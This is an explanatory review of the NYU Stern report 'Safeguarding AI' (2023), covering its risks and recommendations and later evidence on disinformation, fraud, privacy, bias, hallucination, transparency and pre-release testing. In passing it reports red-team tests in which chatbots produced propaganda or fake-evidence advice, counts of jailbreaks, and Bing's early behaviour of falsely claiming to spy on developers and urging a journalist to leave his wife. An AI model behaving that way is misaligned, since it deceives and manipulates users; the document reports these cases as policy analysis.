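# "Safeguarding AI: Addressing the Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2023)

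## The report, its authors and its argument

*Safeguarding AI* (2023), by Paul M. Barrett and Justin Hendrix, is a policy report about generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code in response to a prompt. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, part of New York University's business school, released it on 28 June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT reached the public. In about two dozen pages, Barrett and Hendrix name eight risks and make nine recommendations, four to companies and five to the US government. They argue that regulating the harms AI already does, or could soon do, is the best way to prepare for any threat that later systems might pose to humanity's existence.

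"Safeguarding AI" relies mainly on published material: press reporting, company blogs and technical papers, Senate testimony, a warning from the European police agency Europol, and academic papers, several of which its notes flag as not yet peer reviewed. It contains no original experiments or data. It also draws on an interview with Mutale Nkonde, founder of the nonprofit AI for the People, and emailed answers from Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not respond to requests. The latest events the report discusses date from mid-June 2023, when the European Parliament approved its version of the EU's AI Act.

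### The Center and the authors

According to NYU Stern, Michael Posner and Sarah Labowitz founded its Center for Business and Human Rights in 2013. Posner, the Center's director, had been assistant secretary of state for democracy, human rights and labour under President Obama. The Center describes itself as the first human rights centre at a business school and calls its approach "pro-business, high-standards". The order of the recommendations partly reflects that approach, as Barrett and Hendrix start with steps that companies could take on their own and then turn to Congress.

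Barrett, the lead author, was the Center's deputy director at the time but has since left that post. He had spent nearly 20 years at *The Wall Street Journal* and 12 at *Bloomberg Businessweek*. At the Center, according to its profile *Paul M. Barrett*, he wrote mostly about social media, covering disinformation, outsourced content moderation, political polarisation, and how Congress could strengthen the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to regulate the platforms. Hendrix is chief executive and editor of Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. Before that he ran NYC Media Lab and worked for over a decade on the business side of *The Economist*, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's profile *Justin Hendrix*.

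In the acknowledgments, the two authors thank Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Craigslist founder's foundation, and the Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros set up. Both had been funding the Center's work on technology and democracy. These backgrounds may help explain why the report includes the decline of the news business among its eight risks and uses social media as its main precedent.

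### The months before publication

The San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). Within two months it had 100 million regular users, which Barrett and Hendrix call the fastest start for any app. Google responded by announcing its own chatbot, the Chinese firm Baidu said it was working on one, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, built the technology into its search engine Bing. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that 'surpasses ChatGPT'* notes that the company conceded the model had "many known limitations", including social biases and hallucinations, which are made-up facts that a model presents as true.

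Alarm grew along with the excitement. In March more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of the largest models. On 16 May a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI, and its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, made by software trained on his speeches. He then said that Congress had faced the same choice with social media and "failed to seize that moment". Hendrix published a transcript of the hearing at Tech Policy Press the same day, Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*.

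The main witness was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He told the senators that government intervention "will be critical", a remark that O'Brien (2023) also reported for the Associated Press in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems*. Altman suggested that the government might require licences and tests for models above some threshold of capability. Barrett and Hendrix noted his plea and his signal that OpenAI would keep developing and releasing powerful products with or without regulation.

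Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit unconnected with the NYU centre, published a one-sentence warning that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the three researchers who had shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks. The third, LeCun, had not signed. The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's director, told Roose that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message".

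Barrett and Hendrix quote the statement in their introduction. Their report, with its nine proposals, is in part a reply to it.

### How a large language model works

Most of the report concerns systems that generate text, which are built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical system of interconnected nodes loosely modelled on brain cells. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly one node affects another. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Their values are set automatically during training.

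In the first stage, pre-training, developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the internet. Barrett and Hendrix mention Reddit posts, digitised novels, scientific studies, tweets and Wikipedia entries. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network processes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After a vast number of repetitions, the network has learned grammar, many facts, and the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote the text.

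The design that made this practical is the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017. It lets the network weigh each token against the others around it, so that "bank" counts differently beside "river" than beside "loan". (In their glossary Barrett and Hendrix describe tokens as symbols that encode context. That is a little off: the tokens are the pieces of text, and the transformer works out how they bear on one another.)

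When a user types a prompt, a large language model (LLM) predicts the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is finished. *Safeguarding AI* therefore calls an LLM a kind of "rocket-fueled autocomplete". Altman (2023) made the same comparison in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, likening his company's models to a much larger and more complex version of the auto-complete function on a smartphone. He also explained that the models of the time predicted answers instead of looking them up in a database or on the web, so they could be wrong, because the most likely words are not always accurate.

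After pre-training, a model will continue almost any text, including abuse and instructions for crime, so developers fine-tune it. Barrett and Hendrix describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers for accuracy, toxicity and other qualities, and further training on those ratings makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers also use "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour so that the company can correct it. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 in such ways before its release, and that the finished model refused forbidden requests more than 99% of the time.

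Fine-tuning makes a model less likely to give an unwanted answer, but it does not reliably remove the knowledge behind that answer, and a determined user can sometimes still get the model to give it. Fine-tuning also does not explain why the model answers as it does, which is the question interpretability research studies. The model's abilities are spread across billions of numbers, and developers cannot simply read its reasons from them.

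Since 2023, the later stages of training have become more important. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that improvements were coming increasingly from "post-training", the refinement of a model for particular tasks after its initial training on data, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Pre-training still works much as Barrett and Hendrix described it, but the comparison with autocomplete describes current models less fully than it did GPT-4.

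### The argument

Barrett and Hendrix first argue that LLMs do not in themselves endanger human existence. They cite Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, who had written about ChatGPT in *The New Yorker* that April. Newport argued that because ChatGPT works by predicting words, it is not a few improvements away from HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If a superintelligent machine does emerge, he wrote, "it won't be in the form of a large language model". Newport allowed that superintelligent AI might still be a looming threat, as do Barrett and Hendrix. They ask why anyone should trust developers who cannot fully explain today's models to continue research that might lead to a machine "capable of going rogue".

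LLMs do, however, create more ordinary and immediate dangers. The models write convincing prose at very little cost, which is useful to propagandists and swindlers as well as office workers. They also learn from text full of personal details and bigotry, and they make things up. Barrett and Hendrix first acknowledge the benefits of AI, such as better cancer screening and computer tutors, and they do not want the products banned outright. But they consider talk of killer robots or of the greatest technology of all time a distraction from "the task at hand". The Center's press release, published by AIwire as *New NYU Report Identifies Tangible Threats Posed by Emerging Generative AI* (2023), named disinformation in the 2024 presidential election as one of the most concrete dangers to anticipate.

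Barrett and Hendrix use the history of social media to argue for acting at once on generative AI, before its harms are fully known. In the 2000s the founders of the big platforms promised free speech and personal connection, and won praise for moving fast. The platforms soon filled with racist and misogynist trolls, Russian disinformation operatives and, later, people who took part in the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021. Congress did not begin serious debate on the matter until late 2017. By then, Barrett and Hendrix argue, the companies had so much money and political influence, and the two parties were so far apart, that the industry could escape sustained federal regulation. Dozens of hearings between 2017 and 2022 produced no law to rein it in, whereas the European Union enacted rules on transparency and competition in 2022. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, had drawn the same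 lesson in a newspaper article in May 2023, calling the growth of technology companies two decades earlier "a cautionary tale". Barrett and Hendrix conclude that generative AI "doesn't deserve the deference" that social media enjoyed.

"Safeguarding AI" argues that commercial competition leaves less time to address the risks of generative AI than there was for social media. Microsoft had estimated that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year in advertising. Google had answered with its chatbot Bard and had invested $300 million in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Meta was giving its technology away, hoping that others would adopt it and that profitable products would follow. Such sums give companies reason to release a model before they understand it, and the report's main example is Microsoft's hurried launch of an AI-powered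 Bing. The report predicts that the race will make every present harm worse and leave citizens and their representatives less able to judge the longer-term dangers.

Barrett and Hendrix therefore conclude that governments must first "figure out how to regulate" the risks in front of them if they are ever to deal with threats to the future of humankind. Rules for today's AI would reduce today's hazards and give governments a starting point for dealing with much worse ones. The argument is mostly that governments need practice, since a state that has never regulated AI will be badly placed to regulate a dangerous superintelligence. Interpretability research links present and future risks more directly. Barrett and Hendrix want companies to understand the products they already sell, and they add that the possibility of a dangerous superintelligence makes such research more urgent. They address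 the argument both to people who fear extinction and to those who do not, since they think both should want the same first steps.

Barrett and Hendrix are closer to the extinction statement than the contrast in tone suggests. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) called it "crucial" to address the harms people were already feeling, and Hendrycks wanted industry and governments to confront present and future risks at the same time. Barrett and Hendrix put present risks first and treat addressing them as the way to address future ones. Others have disputed this ordering.

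"Safeguarding AI" identifies eight risks: corporate secrecy and premature release (counted as one), disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, privacy violations, bias and hate speech, hallucination, and the further decline of the news business. It recommends that companies disclose more about training data and methods, test models mainly before release, reveal when AI has generated content, and make their systems interpretable. It recommends that the US government enforce existing laws against AI companies, give a federal regulator more authority over digital industries, require transparency, pass a privacy law, and expand the computing power available to public and academic researchers.

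## Seven harms the report expected, and what has been observed since

Barrett and Hendrix think secrecy and premature release make the other seven risks worse, because outsiders cannot judge a model they know almost nothing about. That risk is better discussed with the remedies they propose. The other seven are harms to particular people or institutions, so later researchers could look for actual cases.

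Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, made one of the broadest searches for harms from generative AI. They took two public databases of AI incidents and kept the 499 in which a generative system was at fault. Two of the researchers coded each incident for the harm done, the people harmed and every cause that applied. The databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and submitted. Deepfake impersonations are probably overrepresented because they make good news stories. Faulty datasets are rarely noticed, and slow harms with no single trigger hardly appear at all. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst case. The counts therefore show fairly well which harms come to public attention, but they are a poor measure of how often each harm occurs.

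### Disinformation

In 2016 a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, employed hundreds of people to create fake American social media accounts by hand. Barrett and Hendrix expected that a handful of people with an LLM could do the same work on a larger scale for far less money. The posts would also lack the misused idioms and clumsy cultural references that can give foreign propagandists away.

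The report's best evidence is a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites. Its staff asked GPT-4 for 100 articles, social media threads and TV scripts in the style of Russian and Chinese state media, people who spread health hoaxes, and well-known conspiracy theorists. GPT-4 produced all 100, including an article that presented the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting as staged. OpenAI replied that the result might reflect NewsGuard's particular prompts, but admitted that no language model was perfect. The test showed that GPT-4's safeguards did little against such requests. Most of the later debate has been about whether people would read or believe such articles, which the test could not measure.

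Barrett and Hendrix had shifted their emphasis within eight months. *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections* (Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal, 2024) listed generative AI second among seven risks to the American vote. The leading threat was "a more familiar source", the distribution of false, hateful and violent content through social media. The platforms had cut back their defences. Elon Musk had fired about 80% of the staff of X, formerly Twitter, and Meta had reduced an elections team of more than 300 people to 60. Barrett and colleagues quoted the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who knew of no convincing case in which a deepfake had made a difference in politics. They answered that the United States had not yet held a national election since ChatGPT's release. They also worried about an indirect effect, that politicians could dismiss real footage as the work of AI, as Donald Trump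 had already done with footage of his gaffes.

For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case from the 2024 elections in a database kept by the magazine *WIRED*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. For each deceptive case, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI, by a hired actor or a Photoshop expert, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Even the robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary was a fixed recording that an impersonator could have made. Cruder fakes made without AI were also far more common, and one count of misinformation about the US election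 found seven times as many of them as AI fakes.

Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to demand. People seek out stories that fit their beliefs and will accept even a clumsy fake if it fits. Additional false stories mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), written for the same institute, reached a similar conclusion from research on persuasion. Campaigns spend heavily but barely change how people vote. One meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram, researchers removed political ads for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates. AI-written propaganda faces the same difficulty. Simon and Altay think politicians'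 willingness to lie mattered much more than such propaganda in 2024.

These reviews are good evidence that AI did not swing the elections of 2024. They are less direct evidence about the mechanism in the 2023 report, which was largely cheap text from covert operators, because a list of known deepfakes would miss most of that text. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also relies on the claim that AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute, which is hard to square with two later cases. In 2025 Anthropic found an operation that used Claude to write false political content and to run more than 100 bot accounts that spread it, according to CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives trying to place almost 100 fabricated stories, by seven imaginary reporters, in small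 and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher who said the copy read as so authentic that legitimate outlets were publishing it. This is very close to what Barrett and Hendrix predicted, with newspapers distributing the stories, but publication does not show that the stories changed any votes.

American campaigns now use AI openly. R Street Institute's *AI and elections what to watch for in 2026* describes the effects in 2024 as far smaller than people had feared, but warns that better tools might bring the harm in 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads on which more than $137 million had been spent, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project called its figure "almost certainly" too low, according to *How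 AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Another showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Death to America". The great majority of the ads came from Republican campaigns, according to Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*.

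That is an enormous increase in spending, but it doesn't measure the ads' effect on voters. Simon and Altay put the cost of the whole 2024 cycle at more than $15 billion, so $137 million would have been under 1% of it. If ordinary ads persuade almost nobody, there is no obvious reason synthetic ones would persuade more people, except where viewers mistake them for real footage.

For *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, whose team had tested the major chatbots while posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning, which surprised Norden because he had expected them to give way and flatter the user. When the team asked for help making fake evidence, all the chatbots gave advice on how to make it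 convincing. Most refused to write a hundred prompts for image generators, but Grok, the chatbot on X, wrote them. Every tool that received the prompts produced at least a fair number of deceptive images or other media, and some added government seals without being asked. The chatbots were also bad at recognising AI-generated images, including their own.

Compared with NewsGuard's 100 out of 100, the Brennan Center's results seem to show progress on text and very little on images. The comparison is rough because NewsGuard asked directly for propaganda, while the Brennan Center spent much of its effort arguing with the chatbots.

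### Cyberattacks, fraud and dangerous information

LLMs can write and repair code, so Barrett and Hendrix expected them to help people with little skill attack banks, pipelines and power grids. They quoted Europol, which in March 2023 considered ChatGPT's safeguards trivial to bypass and called GPT-4 an "invaluable resource" for a would-be criminal without technical knowledge. Their most concrete evidence came from the security firm Check Point, whose analysts saw underground hacking groups experimenting with ChatGPT shortly after its release. They acknowledged that defenders would use the same technology, which Microsoft and Google were already selling for cyber defense.

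Li and colleagues at first treated code as a separate kind of output, alongside text, images, audio and video, but dropped the category because only three incidents involved it. That count is close to worthless as evidence of how common AI-aided hacking is. A company that discovers an intrusion can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote the malicious code, and it may prefer to keep the intrusion quiet. The incidents also date from before June 2025, and models have become much better at programming since.

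There is more evidence on fraud. In 2023, concern about AI-enabled fraud rested mainly on forecasts. Lina Khan of the FTC wrote that generative AI could already write more authentic-seeming messages than the average con artist. Researchers at Google DeepMind had warned in 2022 that models could personalise scam emails in bulk, sustain a conversation with a victim, and imitate a real person's voice. These capabilities would let unskilled criminals run convincing scams.

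Li and colleagues found 198 incidents, about 40% of the total, in which somebody used generative AI to harm others on purpose. The financial harm came mostly from scams, fraud or extortion that used deepfakes. Criminals defrauded several companies by impersonating their senior executives, although the press reports cited for this date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI poses much of a threat to elections, but their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats scams as a separate problem, because a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. Research on mass persuasion gives little reassurance about scams, since a scammer can profit from a single victim while a politician has to sway thousands of voters.

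Barrett and Hendrix discuss dangerous information under the same heading as fraud. OpenAI's testers had obtained helpful answers from an early GPT-4 about killing people cheaply and laundering money. The company trained the model to refuse those questions before release, but conceded that the released version would still help untrained people find the ingredients and methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons faster. Li and colleagues recorded 19 incidents in which someone jailbroke a system, using prompts designed to get past its restrictions, and 13 in which a safety feature failed, compared with 198 cases of deliberate misuse. As far as the reports show, most malicious users did not have a safeguard to get past.

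### Privacy violations

Training data scraped from the internet contain contact details, employment histories and property records. A model can memorise some of this and repeat it to a stranger. Barrett and Hendrix take this point from DeepMind researchers. Their main example of official action is from Italy, where the privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023. The regulator lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI agreed to explain how it collected data and to let Europeans object to its use in training. The case only partly illustrates the risk of memorised training data, because the suspected breach involved users' conversations and payment details. Samsung, Apple and other companies restricted the use of chatbots over a related worry that staff would type trade secrets into them.

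Recorded privacy incidents more often concern how developers obtained data than what their models revealed. Li and colleagues traced 86 incidents to problems with how data was collected or used, and found that the privacy harms among them mostly involved practices such as scraping.

Barrett and Hendrix also put sexual deepfakes under privacy. They described a booming trade in fake pornography and said film stars were its most widely circulated subjects. They noted that Stability AI blocked explicit uses of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but also published the code, so skilled users could remove the filters. Their concern has held up well. In the cases that Li and colleagues examined, psychological harm through malicious use came largely from pornographic images of people made without their knowledge. The victims included teenagers and a college student. Every tool the researchers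 could identify was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion. The US Take It Down Act deals with the spread of these images, but Li and colleagues object that it leaves victims with the burden of getting them removed and does nothing about their creation.

### Bias and hate speech

Bigoted views are more common on the web than in the population, and a model trained on the web learns them. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors made this argument in a 2021 paper that Barrett and Hendrix rely on. Google, where Gebru and Mitchell worked, had blocked them from publishing a paper on the subject in 2020 and later fired both. The best evidence in the 2023 report comes from OpenAI's own testers, who asked an early version of GPT-4 how to express hatred of Jews without Twitter removing the post and got three suggestions. After further training, the released version still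 wrote a tweet hostile to followers of Judaism.

Barrett and Hendrix illustrate the harm such bias could do with a hypothetical company that trains a hiring tool on the résumés of its past successful applicants. If the company had favoured white men, the tool might mark down everyone else. Incident databases rarely capture this kind of harm, because a rejected applicant sees only one rejection and the pattern emerges only when somebody compares many decisions. Li and colleagues attributed 25 incidents to poor training data, a category that also includes factual errors. That low number is weak evidence that the problem has faded. An audit that submits matched applications would be a much better test.

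### Hallucination

In November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a model meant to help scientists with research. It made up mathematical proofs, got historical dates wrong and cited papers that didn't exist. Meta withdrew it after three days. Barrett and Hendrix use the episode to argue that LLMs are inherently prone to making things up, and that this is more dangerous when a chatbot sounds like a trustworthy person. Someone who looks up symptoms on a search engine has to choose between websites that disagree, whereas a chatbot gives them a single fluent answer.

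The report's medical evidence is more favourable to AI. Barrett and Hendrix write that in a Harvard study using 48 short descriptions of patients, with conditions from mild viral illness to heart attack, ChatGPT diagnosed 88% correctly, against 96% for physicians and 54% for lay people. The researchers actually tested GPT-3, an older model, because ChatGPT did not yet allow systematic testing. They also scored generously, counting an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first three. GPT-3's first diagnosis was right in 65% of cases. It compared less well with people at triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, where it scored 71%, slightly below lay people with internet access and well below physicians, who scored 91%.

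Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024), in *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with three newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models listed the right diagnosis among their first three in 98.6% of answers, compared with 95.6% for the physicians, and their triage accuracy rose to 92.4%. Within two years of the original study, the gap with doctors had closed, at least on tidy written cases, though real patients ramble and leave things out. The cases were also public by then, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

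A chatbot that is accurate in one field may still invent facts in another, and chatbots still do badly on elections. Norden told Hendrix that in the Brennan Center's tests, half of all responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and one in three had a factual error. Many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down, so some of the bad citations were not invented. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that before Scotland's election in May 2026, researchers found that chatbots answered 34% of election questions incorrectly and confused candidates with one another. Local facts that change from one election to the next are probably much harder for a model to get right than the symptoms of a heart attack.

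Li and colleagues counted 56 incidents of hallucination, the most frequent cause of harm to a system's own users. Such incidents recurred in court cases. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, passed on fake cases from Google's Bard that ended up in a legal filing, and a Canadian lawyer who cited invented precedents claimed not to have known that ChatGPT could make things up. Barrett and Hendrix worried most about patients and did not single out lawyers, but they were right that the harm occurs because people do not check the output.

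### The news business

Newspapers had been losing advertising to internet companies since the 1990s. Barrett and Hendrix feared that AI would take much of what was left. If a search engine answers a question itself, fewer people click through to the article, and the publisher loses the advertising revenue from those visits. They also expected publishers to use AI as a reason to employ fewer reporters. This was the most speculative of the seven risks, because in 2023 AI-written answers in search were too new for anyone to have measured the loss.

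The use of AI search summaries has spread. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, cited by Xinhua, found that about two in five American voters had received election details through one by the autumn of 2026, though only 1% of respondents considered AI their most credible source of election information. These figures show that readers have an alternative to visiting publishers' sites, but they don't measure how many visits publishers lost or how much of the loss would have happened anyway.

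A second prediction was easier to measure. In May 2023, NewsGuard described 125 websites that published AI-written articles, often to attract clicks and advertising. Barrett and colleagues reported that by December it had found more than 600. These sites compete with real newsrooms for advertising.

### Harms outside the list

The causes that Li and colleagues recorded most often only partly match the seven risks. The numbers overlap because an incident can have several causes, and the matches in the last column are approximate.

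| Cause of the incident | Incidents | Nearest of the seven risks |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 198 | Disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes |
| Problems in collecting or using data | 86 | Privacy violations |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI | 80 | None |
| Hallucination | 56 | Hallucination |
| Output unfit for its setting, such as gibberish | 36 | None |
| Poor training data | 25 | Bias and hate speech |
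| Professional use without proper checking | 23 | Hallucination |

The largest gap is the third row, which covers students who cheat with AI and publishers who replace an illustrator with an image generator. The output in these cases may be good, and the offence is using a machine where people expected a person. Li and colleagues also named a harm they had not found in earlier research, "overburdening ecosystems". Several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online portals, and employers can be overwhelmed by job applications in the same way. The seven risks also omit copyright, over which novelists and newspapers have since sued AI developers.

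Other omissions would not show up in either place, because psychological addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking build up over months, without any single event that marks when they begin.

The incidents also differ from those involving older kinds of AI in who gets hurt. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harmed the person using the system. But Li and colleagues found that most victims of generative AI incidents had not used the system. They included people depicted in deepfakes, companies that paid false invoices, and editors who had to read many bad stories. Someone who makes a fake benefits from it at little risk, and developers have little commercial reason to protect people who are not their customers.

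## Secrecy, early release and the changes the report asked for

### Disclosure

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical paper omitted the model's size, design, training data and training method, and the computing power used to train it. The company cited competition and safety as its reasons. It had started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to "freely collaborate" with others in the field. When The Verge, a technology news site, asked about the change, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever replied, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong."

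To show why outsiders need such details, Barrett and Hendrix quote Ben Schmidt of Nomic, which makes tools for exploring large datasets. Schmidt argued that nobody could decide where not to use GPT-4 without knowing what biases its data contained. Barrett and Hendrix grant that AI companies admit more faults than social media companies do. OpenAI's paper discussed hallucination, and Google acknowledged that Bard often misdescribed its own workings. But these disclosures don't help outsiders look for faults the companies missed.

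Complete openness also carries risks. In February 2023 Meta began offering its model LLaMA to academics, government researchers and others it had vetted, and within days a copy was on 4chan, a message board notorious for hateful content. Barrett and Hendrix cite the leak as a warning about open-source release. They propose a middle course in which vetted outside researchers examine a model's key data and training methods, then publish studies that conceal the company's secrets. But Meta had offered LLaMA to people it had vetted, so the leak really shows the risk of relying on vetting, as their own proposal does.

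In *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, Hendrix (2023) raised this with Irene Solaiman, policy director at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She said the LLaMA leak had made people ask whether they could trust gated access at all or should close models completely. This objection probably does not rule out the middle course, because a leaked account of GPT-4's training data would help OpenAI's rivals but would not give anyone a working model with the safeguards removed.

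The report asks companies to disclose their data sources, the steps they take against bias and privacy violations, the tests they run, and whether they use copyrighted work that they ought to pay for. It also asks Congress to require disclosure, with the most sensitive material open only to vetted researchers. It offers as models two social media bills from 2022 that did not become law, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act and the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act.

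Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have measured what companies voluntarily disclose. They first scored ten developers on 100 indicators in 2023, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average reached 58 in 2024 and then fell to 41.

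Part of that drop occurred because the researchers made several indicators harder in 2025 and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies they had scored before averaged close to 50. But companies also became less willing to take part. The share that agreed to prepare a transparency report fell from 74% to 30%, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, scored nothing for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, which OpenAI had also withheld for GPT-4.

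IBM scored 95, so a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, at least if its customers are other businesses. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it. Releasing a model openly does not guarantee full disclosure either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open source, examined 16 notable open releases and found none that included a full account of how its training data was put together.

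Lawmakers outside Congress have required more disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Two California laws took effect in January 2026, one requiring a summary of training datasets and the other requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks. A summary shows roughly where the data came from, which is far less than Schmidt would need to look for bias.

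### Testing before release

On 2 February 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would identify and reduce the harms of its AI products "ahead of time". Five days later Microsoft launched its AI-powered Bing, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told journalists that "a race starts today". Bing insisted to early users that the year was 2022 and falsely claimed to have spied on Microsoft's developers through their webcams. It told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton told Barrett and Hendrix that Roose's experience was "an extreme outlier" and that the company had stopped the behaviour within 24 hours.

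In March Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which made sure that product designers applied the company's AI principles. The team reportedly had 30 people in 2020 and seven when it closed. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about earlier cuts, in which a vice president, John Montgomery, told staff that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, so this kind of work continued.

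Barrett and Hendrix want companies to keep a system in the laboratory until they have proved it "safe and effective" for its intended use. They add that nobody tests a new aeroplane design with passengers on board. The phrase "safe and effective" comes from drug approval, by way of the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The comparison with drugs is hard to apply. A drug treats a particular condition, and researchers can count how many patients recover in a trial. People use the same chatbot for homework, contracts, computer code and company, so its "intended use" covers almost everything. There was also no agreed set of tests. Solaiman told Hendrix that AI had no standards bodies for evaluation and that researchers judged performance by arbitrary benchmarks, which often ignored social effects. She gave the example of a model that a user had fine-tuned on some of the worst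 content on 4chan. The model was not particularly capable, so it would have passed any test for dangerous abilities alone, but Hugging Face took it down because of what it wrote.

The companies replied that some faults appear only when very many people use a product. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," said Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalled that developers had learned only after release that a language model could write websites in JavaScript. He also worried that he might build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it. Barrett and Hendrix consider it unacceptable to use the public as "guinea pigs". They accept monitoring after release only in addition to thorough testing.

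A developer can release a model first to a few thousand people who know they are testing it, and widen access as the results come in. The companies are right that a million users will try things that no test team thought of, but Bing's worst behaviour was not especially hard to find. Microsoft reported about a week after the launch that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and an employee could have discovered that in an afternoon.

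Practice in late 2026 is closer to what the report recommended. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described its use of safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The same month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

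Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes one underlying model offered under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. OpenAI restricted its own cybersecurity model to vetted users the same week, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

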